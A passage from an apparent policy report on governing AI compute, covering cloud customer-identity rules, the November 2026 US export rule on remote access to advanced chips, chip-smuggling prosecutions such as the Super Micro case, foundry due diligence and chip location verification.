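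The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two orders in one proposed rule. Cloud companies would have had to collect every customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. This was a modest step up from existing practice, since companies had told the department that they normally asked only for an email address and a way to pay. Companies would also have had to verify the details of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. If a company could not do so, it would have had to follow a written plan for refusing the account, watching it more closely or closing it. The plan also had to give honest customers who failed the check a way to resolve the problem.

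Under the proposal, a cloud company would have had to report a foreign customer's training run if it knew or had reason to know of it. According to Allison and Triolo, the report would have covered the expected amount of compute, the start and end dates, the model and the customer's security practices. An American cloud company would also have had 30 days to end its relationship with a foreign reseller of its services after receiving evidence that the reseller was not checking its customers. Deliberate violations could have led to criminal penalties.

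These rules would have done little to enforce an AI agreement. If the forty-person company and its owners were American, the cloud company would have recorded their details without verifying them, and reported nothing. The Department of Commerce also exempted the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, so a customer could have avoided the checks by signing with a subsidiary abroad. The government could have blocked accounts connected with hacking, but as Heim and colleagues noted, it had no explicit power to make a provider stop a training run on the grounds that the model might later be dangerous.

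California's legislature came closer to what an agreement would need. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have covered customers of any nationality who rented enough compute to train a model above 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. Operators of computing clusters would have had to identify these customers, ask about their business purpose, assess whether they intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down everything they were running. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. California adopted SB 53 a year later, but it puts no such duties on cluster operators.

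SB 1047 also had a gap. It defined a computing cluster as machines on a fast network that could together perform at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. An operator with slightly fewer would have had no duties, even though a customer using the whole cluster could have reached 10^26 operations in about a month. The forty-person company's 10,000 chips have less than a quarter of the threshold capacity, so a small AI cloud that owned no larger cluster could have served the company without asking it any questions.

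The bill also set low penalties for cluster operators, up to $50,000 for a first violation. That is trivial next to a $150 million contract, though banking history suggests that a fairly small penalty can sometimes change an industry's habits. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely neglected their duty to report large cash transactions until 1985, when the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then rose sharply.

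President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports in the Commerce proposal. The identity checks rested on his own earlier order, and Ramzanali notes that his second administration suggested it would support them. But the department had not issued a final rule by September 2025 and does not appear to have issued one since. Ramzanali's model bill would give the department 90 days to finish the rule but would require it to remove the training-report requirement, which some civil society groups had criticized as hard to administer and unrelated to any proven risk.

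| | Department of Commerce proposal, 2024 | SB 1047, 2024 | Ramzanali's model bill, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose identity must the provider check? | Foreign customers of any size | All customers able to train a covered model | Foreign customers of any size |
| Training runs | Report those of foreign customers | Assess whether the customer intends one | No duty |
| Cutting off customers | On government orders, for hacking | Provider must be able to shut them down | On government orders, for hacking |
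| How long to keep records | Two years after the account closes or was last used | Seven years | Two years after the account closes or was last used |
| Outcome | No final rule | Vetoed | Not enacted |

The United States has since turned to export controls. Since November 19, 2026, a rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

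A state carrying out an AI agreement could combine SB 1047, which covers the right customers, with the reporting and reseller rules in the Commerce proposal. It would do better to pass a statute than to rely on an executive order. Both American orders depended heavily on a 1970s economic emergency law, and Allison and Triolo warned that stretching that law too far might lead to a court challenge that also endangered the sanctions system.

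### Privacy, trade secrets, cost and foreign clouds

Customers pay cloud companies partly to keep their work private, and many would object to a provider that inspected it for the government. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme uses only identity documents and figures that the provider already has for billing. This answers most of the objection, but Heim and colleagues concede that detailed measurements from inside a machine could reveal something about a customer's data. They want providers to state in their contracts what they collect and how they use it. A state could also limit these measurements to customers who rent enough chips to approach the threshold, since the provider doesn't need them for anyone else.

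Trade secrets are a more serious problem. Under the Commerce proposal, the US government would have learned when a foreign company was training a large model and how the company protected it. A group of French experts warned President Macron that the American plans threatened trade secrets and could strengthen American dominance in AI. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers could instead report to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed rules. The cloud company would only confirm that the developer had notified its government. An AI agreement with a national register in each state would work similarly. A French developer could register in Paris, and its American provider would need to see only the registration number and the permitted number of operations.

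Cloud companies also worry about the cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial firms worldwide spent $274 billion in 2022 complying with financial crime rules. Banks have to check millions of customers, but a compute threshold would affect only a few customers of a few providers. The Commerce proposal lacked this advantage because it covered foreign customers of every size and a very wide range of services, including some that only direct internet traffic. The industry group i2Coalition (2024) complained that the scope was incoherent and that the department had not explained what an adequate program would look like. It also argued that the proposal did not account for which companies have access to customer information. These are good reasons to write a narrower rule, but weaker objections to checks on the few customers who rent 10,000 chips.

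A small AI cloud would still bear the cost despite the threshold. The Commerce proposal would have let American resellers adopt the identity program of the cloud company whose services they sold. A small AI cloud that owns its chips has no larger cloud company to rely on in this way, so the authority might have to provide a standard program or do some of the checks itself. Egan and Heim suggest that government staff could investigate some customers directly.

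The hardest objection to answer is that customers will leave. Some companies told the Commerce Department that foreign customers would move to clouds based in other countries if the US government could cut off their access. Egan and Heim accept that a country acting alone could drive away customers who value privacy and, over time, weaken its own industry. They propose starting with diplomacy, particularly with European countries and Japan, and threatening to withhold American chips if that fails. Allison and Triolo are less confident that pressure would work, because the Netherlands and Japan resented American demands over chip-making equipment. They also expect that a purely American scheme could help European politicians who want to favor local clouds.

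An AI agreement would weaken this objection, because every participating state would put the same duties on its own providers. A customer that moved from an American cloud to a French one would face the same questions. It could still move to a state outside the agreement, but only if a provider there had thousands of advanced chips. In 2023 Egan and Heim cited an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, only a minority of which contained AI chips. The forty-person company needs 20 megawatts, so its choice of sites outside the agreement would depend largely on where chip vendors had been willing to sell.

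## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

The closest working model of gatekeeper duties for compute is a US export control that took effect on November 19, 2026. It restricts data centers outside the United States that rent advanced chips to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Although it is one country's rule and not an agreement between states, it makes a compute provider's legal position depend on who its customers are and how much compute they rent. Earlier American proposals never got far enough to do this.

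### When renting out chips was not an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, long treated renting out computers as outside its rules. In 2008 a company asked BIS whether cloud computing counted as an export, noting that a provider could not see what its customers were running. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion that the service was not subject to the export rules, because a provider of computing capacity ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. It still needed a license if it knew that its service would directly help certain countries build missiles, or help anyone make chemical or biological weapons. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access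 to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

This left a large gap once the United States stopped selling its best chips to China, because a Chinese company could rent the same chips in Malaysia. *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from November 2025 that Alibaba, ByteDance and others were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centers across the region. Serving Chinese technology companies from such sites was legal at the time, though BIS now makes claims about some of these past arrangements that Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

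BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows the 2009 position. Renting out a chip is still not an export in itself. The license requirement applies to the movement of the chip, and BIS treats a later change in who uses it as a new transfer.

### Who needs a license

The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a license from anyone who exports advanced chips or servers, or passes them on abroad, knowing that they will go into a data center that provides a significant amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS decides applications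 case by case.

The rule applies to compute providers as well as vendors. Suppose a Malaysian company orders 10,000 chips for a new data center and has already promised Alibaba remote access to them. The server maker that ships the chips needs a license if it knows about the promise. If the Malaysian company instead buys the chips for local customers and signs Alibaba as a customer a year later, the Malaysian company needs the license. According to Morrison Foerster, even an operator that had no part in the original sale would need one.

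The rule also covers indirect access, so the license requirement still applies if the Malaysian company rents the chips to a reseller that then rents them to Alibaba. BIS has also closed off a common way around export controls, which is to build a small share of American parts into a foreign product. A foreign-made server containing covered American chips remains covered, however small the chips' share of its value.

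A data center in Virginia seems to be outside the rule, even if it serves the same customer, because its chips never leave the country. The rule is therefore stricter on foreign providers than on providers the United States could supervise directly.

A second license requirement covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they send BIS the required reports every month. This exemption applies only to the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company in Singapore would still come under section 744.24 if it served Alibaba. The rule also tightens checks on the foundries that make chips for foreign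 designers.

### How many chips the threshold allows

Section 744.24 applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations, and both give a TPP of about 15,800. Unlike a plain operation count, TPP therefore does not depend on the precision a developer uses.

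The makers' published speeds give these figures:

| Chip | Peak speed, in trillions of operations a second | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 990 at 16 bits | 15,800 | about 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 at 16 bits | 20,900 | about 575 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 at 16 bits | 36,000 | about 335 |
| Nvidia B300 | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 200 |

The figures for the H200 and the MI325X are consistent with an earlier rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which gives both as examples of chips under 21,000 TPP. The B300's TPP is high because of its 4-bit performance, so it probably overstates how much faster the B300 trains a model than a B200 does.

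The threshold is low compared with that of the ban on unregistered training runs. The forty-person company's 10,000 chips have a TPP of about 360 million, thirty times the threshold. A customer with 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS set the threshold with both training and running advanced models in mind, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

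The limit also applies to the capacity a customer rents, not the computation it does. A customer that rents 800 H200s for a week exceeds the limit, even though one that stays under it by renting 700 for ten years could do far more computation. Providers can apply the rule easily because their own contracts show how many chips each customer has. But because the limit is a fixed amount of TPP, the number of chips it allows will keep falling as chips get faster.

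The rule is less clear about whose chips a provider has to add together. BIS refers in one place to compute for "an entity" and in another to compute for "companies". A data center with twenty Chinese customers, each renting 100 H200s, would be under the limit if it counted their chips separately and well over it if it counted them together. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the counting method to be among the main subjects of public comment, which is open until January 19, 2027.

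An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading one customer over several of its buildings, because section 744.24 counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. A customer could still try to use unrelated providers, but it would need about 31 of them to assemble the forty-person company's computing power in portions below the limit, and training one model across that many sites would be slow and difficult. If the customer connected the sites, they might count as linked, but the providers might not know about one another.

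### What a provider has to know about its customer

A company breaks section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the customer. As in the rest of export law, awareness of a high probability is enough. BIS adds that, to comply, data centers and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers and check whether anyone in China or the other listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them.

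Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) traces the headquarters test for chip sales to November 2023, when BIS began to require a license for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. Many exporters were unsure whether the requirement had survived a change of policy in 2025, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it had. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* advises sellers to find out who a customer's parent company is and where it is headquartered before they ship. Since November 2026, data centers have had similar reasons to investigate customers that only rent access to chips.

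The test is easy to apply when customers are open about who they are. Alibaba, for example, has its headquarters in China, and no data center manager could plausibly deny knowing that. Disguised customers are much harder to identify. A Chinese developer could have a nominee in Singapore form a company with no parent, and that company's headquarters would be in Singapore on paper. The operator would have to find out who controls the nominee.

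Careful checks would also cost more as a share of the contract than they would for a very large customer. At $5 per chip-hour, 335 B200s bring in about $15 million a year, so a $200,000 investigation would take about 1.4% of that revenue. The operator also has to check all its large customers, because it cannot tell which ones have Chinese parents without checking.

The headquarters test would be the wrong test for an AI agreement. Under section 744.24, a provider needs a license to serve a Chinese company even if the company only runs a harmless model, while a French or American company can train any model it likes. An agreement would have to base its test on what the customer does. That is harder for a provider to establish than where the customer's parent company is based, though a national register of permitted training runs would help.

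### Recommender systems and existing customers

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show people, because it does not think they pose the same threat. Garekar says the exemption will likely benefit TikTok's local operations and Sea Limited, a Singapore internet company.

Operators that rely on the exemption again have to tell one kind of computing job from another, which is difficult. Companies such as ByteDance, which created TikTok, train both recommender systems and large language models, and either can use thousands of chips. The operator has to trust the customer's description of the job or check it against power use and network traffic. If the customer rents one cluster for both, even an honest description may be out of date within weeks.

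Data centers that were serving such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that don't get one must stop the service or "face future export restrictions". In its more lenient May guidance, BIS (2026) told genuine data-center operators that they could keep using the chips they had until further notice.

This threat works much like a ban on adding chips. Such a ban would hurt a fast-growing AI cloud but have little effect on an operator that already has all the chips it wants or can buy from Huawei.

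The ordinary export penalties are heavier. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. In civil cases, BIS can fine a company $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and can cut it off from American goods.

A fine of twice the transaction's value may not deter much by itself. If officials valued the transaction at the customer's bill and caught every violation, a provider could expect to profit from serving any customer it thought less than 50% likely to be forbidden. Officials could instead use the value of the chips, which would usually make the fine larger. Most providers, though, probably worry more about losing their supply of chips.

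### Chips sold to China with conditions

The rule of January 2026 covers chips shipped to China itself. BIS used to refuse licenses by default for chips as powerful as the H200. It now considers applications case by case if the exporter certifies that several conditions are met. For example, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers.

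One condition is a KYC duty. The buyer must have "rigorous" procedures to keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely, and the application must describe them. The buyer must also agree to limit the computing services it sells, including training and running models. The exporter must supply a list of remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or any of five other countries, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them.

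A named list is easier to enforce than a general duty of care, because the authority only has to find a missing name. But the exporter is vouching for checks that another company will carry out in a country where American inspectors have little access. The data center's customers may also change soon after the exporter applies. BIS plans to confirm the certifications routinely by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. If a certification turns out to be false, BIS can refuse the next license but cannot easily recover the chips.

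Together, the two rules also produce an odd result. A Chinese company that wants to buy H200s for its own data center in China can have its application reviewed case by case. If it wants to buy the same chips for a data center in Malaysia, BIS applies a presumption of denial. If it rents them in Malaysia above the threshold, the provider's application is again reviewed case by case.

### Support and objections in Washington

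The argument for the November rule is that a ban on selling chips to certain companies achieves much less if those companies can rent the chips across the border. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments.

The House of Representatives had already passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, according to 황. The act would let the government restrict access from China and other countries of concern to advanced technology through the cloud. It does not appear to have become law by early December, but it may still pass as part of the annual defense bill, to which members of Congress often try to attach chip measures. The act would give the government a firmer legal basis for controlling rentals, which BIS now has to regulate through the movement of chips.

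BIS relied instead on the 2018 act and issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments. Johnson notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies.

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. The outside authorship matters for enforcement because BIS still has to issue the licenses and find the violators. 황 also cites an Axios report that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had delayed a crackdown on chip smuggling that President Trump ordered. If the report is right, the official in charge of the rule may not strongly support it.

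BIS would have many customers to monitor, because the world's AI compute could supply about 26,000 of them at this threshold. Most will be neither Chinese nor in the countries that worry BIS most, and many will be in the United States. Even so, the agency would need reliable information about customers in buildings it has no right to enter.

### What Singapore and Malaysia think of it

It needs the host states for that information. Singapore's government responded to the rule politely. It promised to study the details, talk to affected companies and look for ways to keep "trusted access" to chips for Singapore's own firms. It also said that it does not condone companies that use their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws.

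Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had given it little help with its investigations, despite repeated requests, particularly over the server maker Supermicro. Singapore is examining whether companies made false declarations when they bought servers. The United States is asking foreign governments and firms to help enforce its rules, but the complaint suggests that US agencies have not always helped in return.

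Malaysia has more to lose, because cheap land and power have made it a center for foreign data centers. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg shortly before the rule came out that tighter American controls would reduce demand for AI computing in the region's existing and planned data centers. He expected Malaysia to suffer most, with some effect on Thailand and Indonesia. Malaysia's government was also considering its own law to oversee data centers and their use of advanced chips. Such a law would help enforcement more than another American rule, because Malaysian inspectors can enter a Malaysian data center. BIS also threatens consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, which may partly explain Malaysia's interest.

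Local providers also object to the rule's effect on competition. Garekar expects a two-tier market in Singapore, in which local operators need a license for every shipment of advanced chips while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. Treating providers differently makes the rule easier to enforce, but it gives other countries a reason to see the rule as industrial policy. An AI agreement with such unequal treatment would have trouble attracting members.

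Listing only five countries may also move the problem elsewhere. Days before the rule came out, according to 황, officials were planning to include Norway and South Africa. Sellers do not need the country license for either, so a customer looking for lightly supervised chips might try one of them next. Section 744.24 would still apply, but it depends on someone knowing who the customer is.

### A knowledge standard with a duty to check

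Section 744.24 sets a knowledge standard, so an operator that suspects a customer has a Chinese parent may prefer not to find out. The requirement of robust due diligence is meant to prevent this. Its effect depends on how BIS treats an operator that skips the checks and turns out to have served a forbidden customer. A lazy operator is fairly safe if BIS has to prove that the operator deliberately avoided the facts. But if BIS punishes the failure to check in itself, the rule comes close to act-based liability, which suits identity checks best.

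BIS tried a stricter approach in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign company at least half owned by them. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) describes the liability as strict, so an exporter could be punished even if it did not know who the owner was. Within weeks, after trade talks with China, the government suspended the rule for a year. A knowledge standard is easier for companies to comply with, and perhaps easier for a government to keep in force.

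The rule's knowledge standard may be good enough at first. The largest known renters, such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, have made little effort to hide who they are, because they had no need to until November. An operator that keeps serving them above the threshold without a license will find it hard to deny knowledge, and a few prosecutions might be enough to end the open trade. After that, the remaining customers will have a strong reason to hide behind other companies, and the authority will depend on how well operators check who their customers are.

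A knowledge standard also burdens honest customers less than strict liability does. But an operator still has a reason to turn away lawful customers with any Chinese connection, because a license application takes time and may fail. A start-up with two Chinese investors could lose access to chips this way even though its headquarters and parent company are in Singapore.

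## What chip and server sellers can be held to

A data-center operator can end service if it learns after service begins that its customer is a front for someone else. The company that sold the operator its chips can't cut off the customer unless it kept some control over them. A contract can give the seller a right to inspect the chips or forbid their resale, and a lease leaves it the legal owner. A designer could also build a chip that reports its location or stops working unless it regularly receives permission.

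The duties a seller can fairly be given depend on the stage of the sale. Before the sale, it can investigate the buyer and refuse to sell. At delivery, it can check that the machines reach the building named in the order. Afterward, it can usually do little more than look for missing machines and report them. Most of the evidence on how well these measures work comes from American efforts to prevent diversion, which means moving lawfully sold chips to a buyer, place or use that the law forbids.

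### Checking the buyer before the sale

A seller can ask a buyer for the same identity and ownership documents that a cloud company would ask for. It can also ask where the machines will go and how the site gets its power.

Some suspicious buyers would fail very simple checks. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Florida case in which the alleged buyer of chips bound for China was a company called Janford Realtor. Prosecutors said it had never completed a real-estate deal. A seller could have checked this buyer by asking why a realtor needed the chips and where it would run them.

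Other buyers are harder to catch because their paperwork is in order. In a Los Angeles case, the labels listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and exports to neither country required a license at the time. Buyers can also pass on chips they bought openly. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States later leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. A seller can make its resellers name their customers, but it has to trust much of what they say.

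How carefully a seller screens buyers probably depends on its profit margin. Suppose BIS discovers half of all diversions and always fines the seller twice the transaction's value. The expected fine on a $100 million order is $100 million times the probability that the buyer will divert it. A server maker with a 10% margin would refuse buyers it thought more than 10% likely to divert, while a chip designer with a 70% margin would set the threshold at 70%. Super Micro and Nvidia, respectively, have had roughly these gross margins in recent years. The same fine is therefore a much weaker deterrent for the designer, except during a shortage, when refusing a buyer costs it almost nothing.

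### The Super Micro case

In the largest prosecution so far, the alleged organizers included senior people at the seller. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert servers made by Super Micro, an American company, to China. The allegations appear in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. One defendant has since pleaded guilty, but the evidence has not been tested at trial.

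Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro and was a board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang had executives at a company in Southeast Asia order servers in that company's name. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Super Micro's compliance staff received false documents that named the Southeast Asian company as the final user.

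That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but it does not say how much went there in total.

Super Micro audited the buyer, and its compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that the machines on display were non-working copies of servers already in China. They also allege in the indictment that one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

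The conspirators allegedly reused some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. A recording from December 18, 2025, the day before the inspection, is said to show Sun and others loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them from one machine to another. Prosecutors say Sun then answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

Better checks would not have been expensive. For example, Super Micro could have asked for the buyer's electricity contract. If each of the 2,107 servers held eight chips, a common number, the buyer had nearly 17,000 chips and would have needed about 34 megawatts to run them. It was supposedly keeping them in storage, but few genuine customers leave so many expensive, fast-aging chips in boxes.

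The auditors could also have switched on some of the servers. If a fraction *f* of the machines are dummies and an auditor tests *n* chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one dummy is approximately

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If nearly every machine was a dummy, testing one or two would have been enough. Even if smugglers had replaced only one server in ten, testing thirty would have caught them about 96% of the time. An auditor who only counts boxes and stickers cannot get that assurance, however many there are.

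Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on May 3, 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan, according to prosecutors, and remains at large. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026. He must give prosecutors information and testimony if asked. He is under home detention in New York until his sentencing, set for September 8, 2027.

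Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that Super Micro put Liaw and another employee on leave and dropped a contractor, and that its shares fell 20% the day after prosecutors unsealed the charges. Liaw's lawyer has disclosed that Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Subpoenas are demands for evidence, and companies that are not suspects also receive them.

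If a court convicts Liaw, prosecutors could argue that Super Micro is liable as his employer, though so far they have described its compliance team as a victim of the deception. A law requiring sellers to test a random sample of servers would avoid the question of who deceived whom, because the authority would only have to prove that the seller had not run the test.

### Whom prosecutors have charged

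On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade, a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley. According to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), a three-count indictment accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send servers to China. If the allegations are true, Lui sold the servers as a middleman, with the chip designer and the server maker above him in the supply chain.

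The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes another case, in which three people allegedly tried to buy chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. The defendants are again the would-be buyers.

| Matter | Alleged scale | Charged | Chip designer or server maker charged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion in purchases by one buyer | Two senior employees and a broker | No |
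| Earthmade | Over $300 million | The owner of a reseller | No |
| Thailand route | Millions of dollars | Three would-be buyers | No |
| Megaspeed | Under investigation | Nobody, as of mid-November 2026 | No |

The Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, by the government's count in November 2026. Taiwan has also brought cases. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips had reached China.

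Companies at the top of the chain have so far avoided charges in these cases. That is to be expected when liability depends on what the seller knew and smugglers give the seller a believable story. Criminal cases against individuals may still make sellers more careful, because executives would have to serve any prison sentence themselves, while a company might recover a fine by charging customers more.

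### Nvidia and Megaspeed

On November 16, 2026, after a week of press reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore buyer of Nvidia chips, the US Departments of Commerce and Justice gave their own account in the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026).

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

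The statement does not find that Megaspeed diverted chips or that Nvidia broke any rule. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) says no charges had been reported against either company as of November 11.

The dates suggest that Nvidia can stop selling to a customer within weeks once it has a reason. At least four months passed between the start of the investigation and the request for records, and the government has not said whether it warned Nvidia sooner. Investigators sometimes need secrecy, but a seller that doesn't know a buyer is under suspicion will probably keep shipping. Under an AI agreement, the authority could give sellers a confidential list of buyers whose orders they must delay.

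YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) alleges that officials told investigators to clear any contact with Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, after Nvidia's lawyer called him. YAC News is a little-known outlet, and Commerce has not said who gave the order. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the department's handling of the inquiry, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records. If the allegation is true, it would be a serious problem for gatekeeper liability, which depends on officials being able to question the largest gatekeepers.

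### What a foundry must assume

US rules rely on a foundry's knowledge of its customers' designs. They require the foundry to presume that certain chips are restricted until it has evidence that they are not.

The rules followed a failure at TSMC, which US law had barred from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that chips TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, calls Sophgo a front company and says Huawei obtained millions of dies (bare pieces of silicon, before packaging) through it. If each die had a third of the speed of an H100, two million would equal about 670,000 H100s, which is about as much computing power as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought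 into China by the end of 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, usually called the foundry due-diligence rule. It was meant to give foundries "objective, bright-line rules" for vetting new customers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that the rule addressed a loophole in the strictest controls, which exclude some chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers. A dishonest designer could avoid those controls by calling its AI chip something else.

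Under the rule, a foundry that ships an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip is a data-center AI chip and needs a license. The foundry can overcome this presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer, or if the designer has "authorized" status, which lasts up to 180 days while BIS considers the designer's application. Shipping chips for an authorized designer requires extra checks and quarterly reports.

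Chips from other designers must be shown to fall below a size limit. The original rule set the main limit at 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. The foundry can confirm the count if it packages the chip itself. Otherwise, a packaging company approved by BIS can. Packaging is a good point for this check because a bare die may look modest until it is joined to other dies and high-bandwidth memory.

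The presumption removes much of the benefit of not checking, because a foundry without answers cannot hand over the chip without a license. The rule is also fairly easy to administer, since few foundries can make such chips and transistors are simple to count.

A presumption works only if the government enforces it. According to Tom's Hardware, a Trump administration announcement in May 2025 left it unclear whether foundries still had to comply, and in August 2026 Moolenaar wrote to demand that they comply.

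The November 2026 rule kept the presumption and made it harder to overcome. According to Morrison Foerster, designers without approved or authorized status now have fewer ways to rebut it, depending on where they or their ultimate parents are based. BIS aimed the change at designers in places where advanced chips require a license. A Chinese company that sets up a design firm in a third country can no longer rely on a packager's assurance to get its chips out of the foundry. Legitimate young design firms in the same places will also have to wait longer.

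An AI agreement could adopt the presumption almost unchanged. The participating states would need to know how many AI chips exist, and a few foundries could tell them about most new ones.

### Finding chips after delivery

Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would extend sellers' duties past delivery. In November 2026 lawmakers were negotiating whether to include it in the annual defense bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version a House committee passed in March. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require that exported advanced chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can verify whether anyone has diverted them. Commerce would choose the mechanism.

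According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the main options are inspections of the buyer's site, attestations by companies and location signals from the chips. Attestations are the cheapest and the weakest. The alleged Super Micro conspirators easily produced false documents.

Inspections are better if they are a surprise. The bill refers to "periodic" audits, and Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a buyer could prepare for these. The Super Micro allegations support the objection, because people allegedly had time to disguise the dummies the night before the inspectors came. A seller would need a contract that allows visits at short notice and a host state that lets its inspectors in.

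The location option would have a chip signal where it is when it comes online. One way to do this relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so

maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

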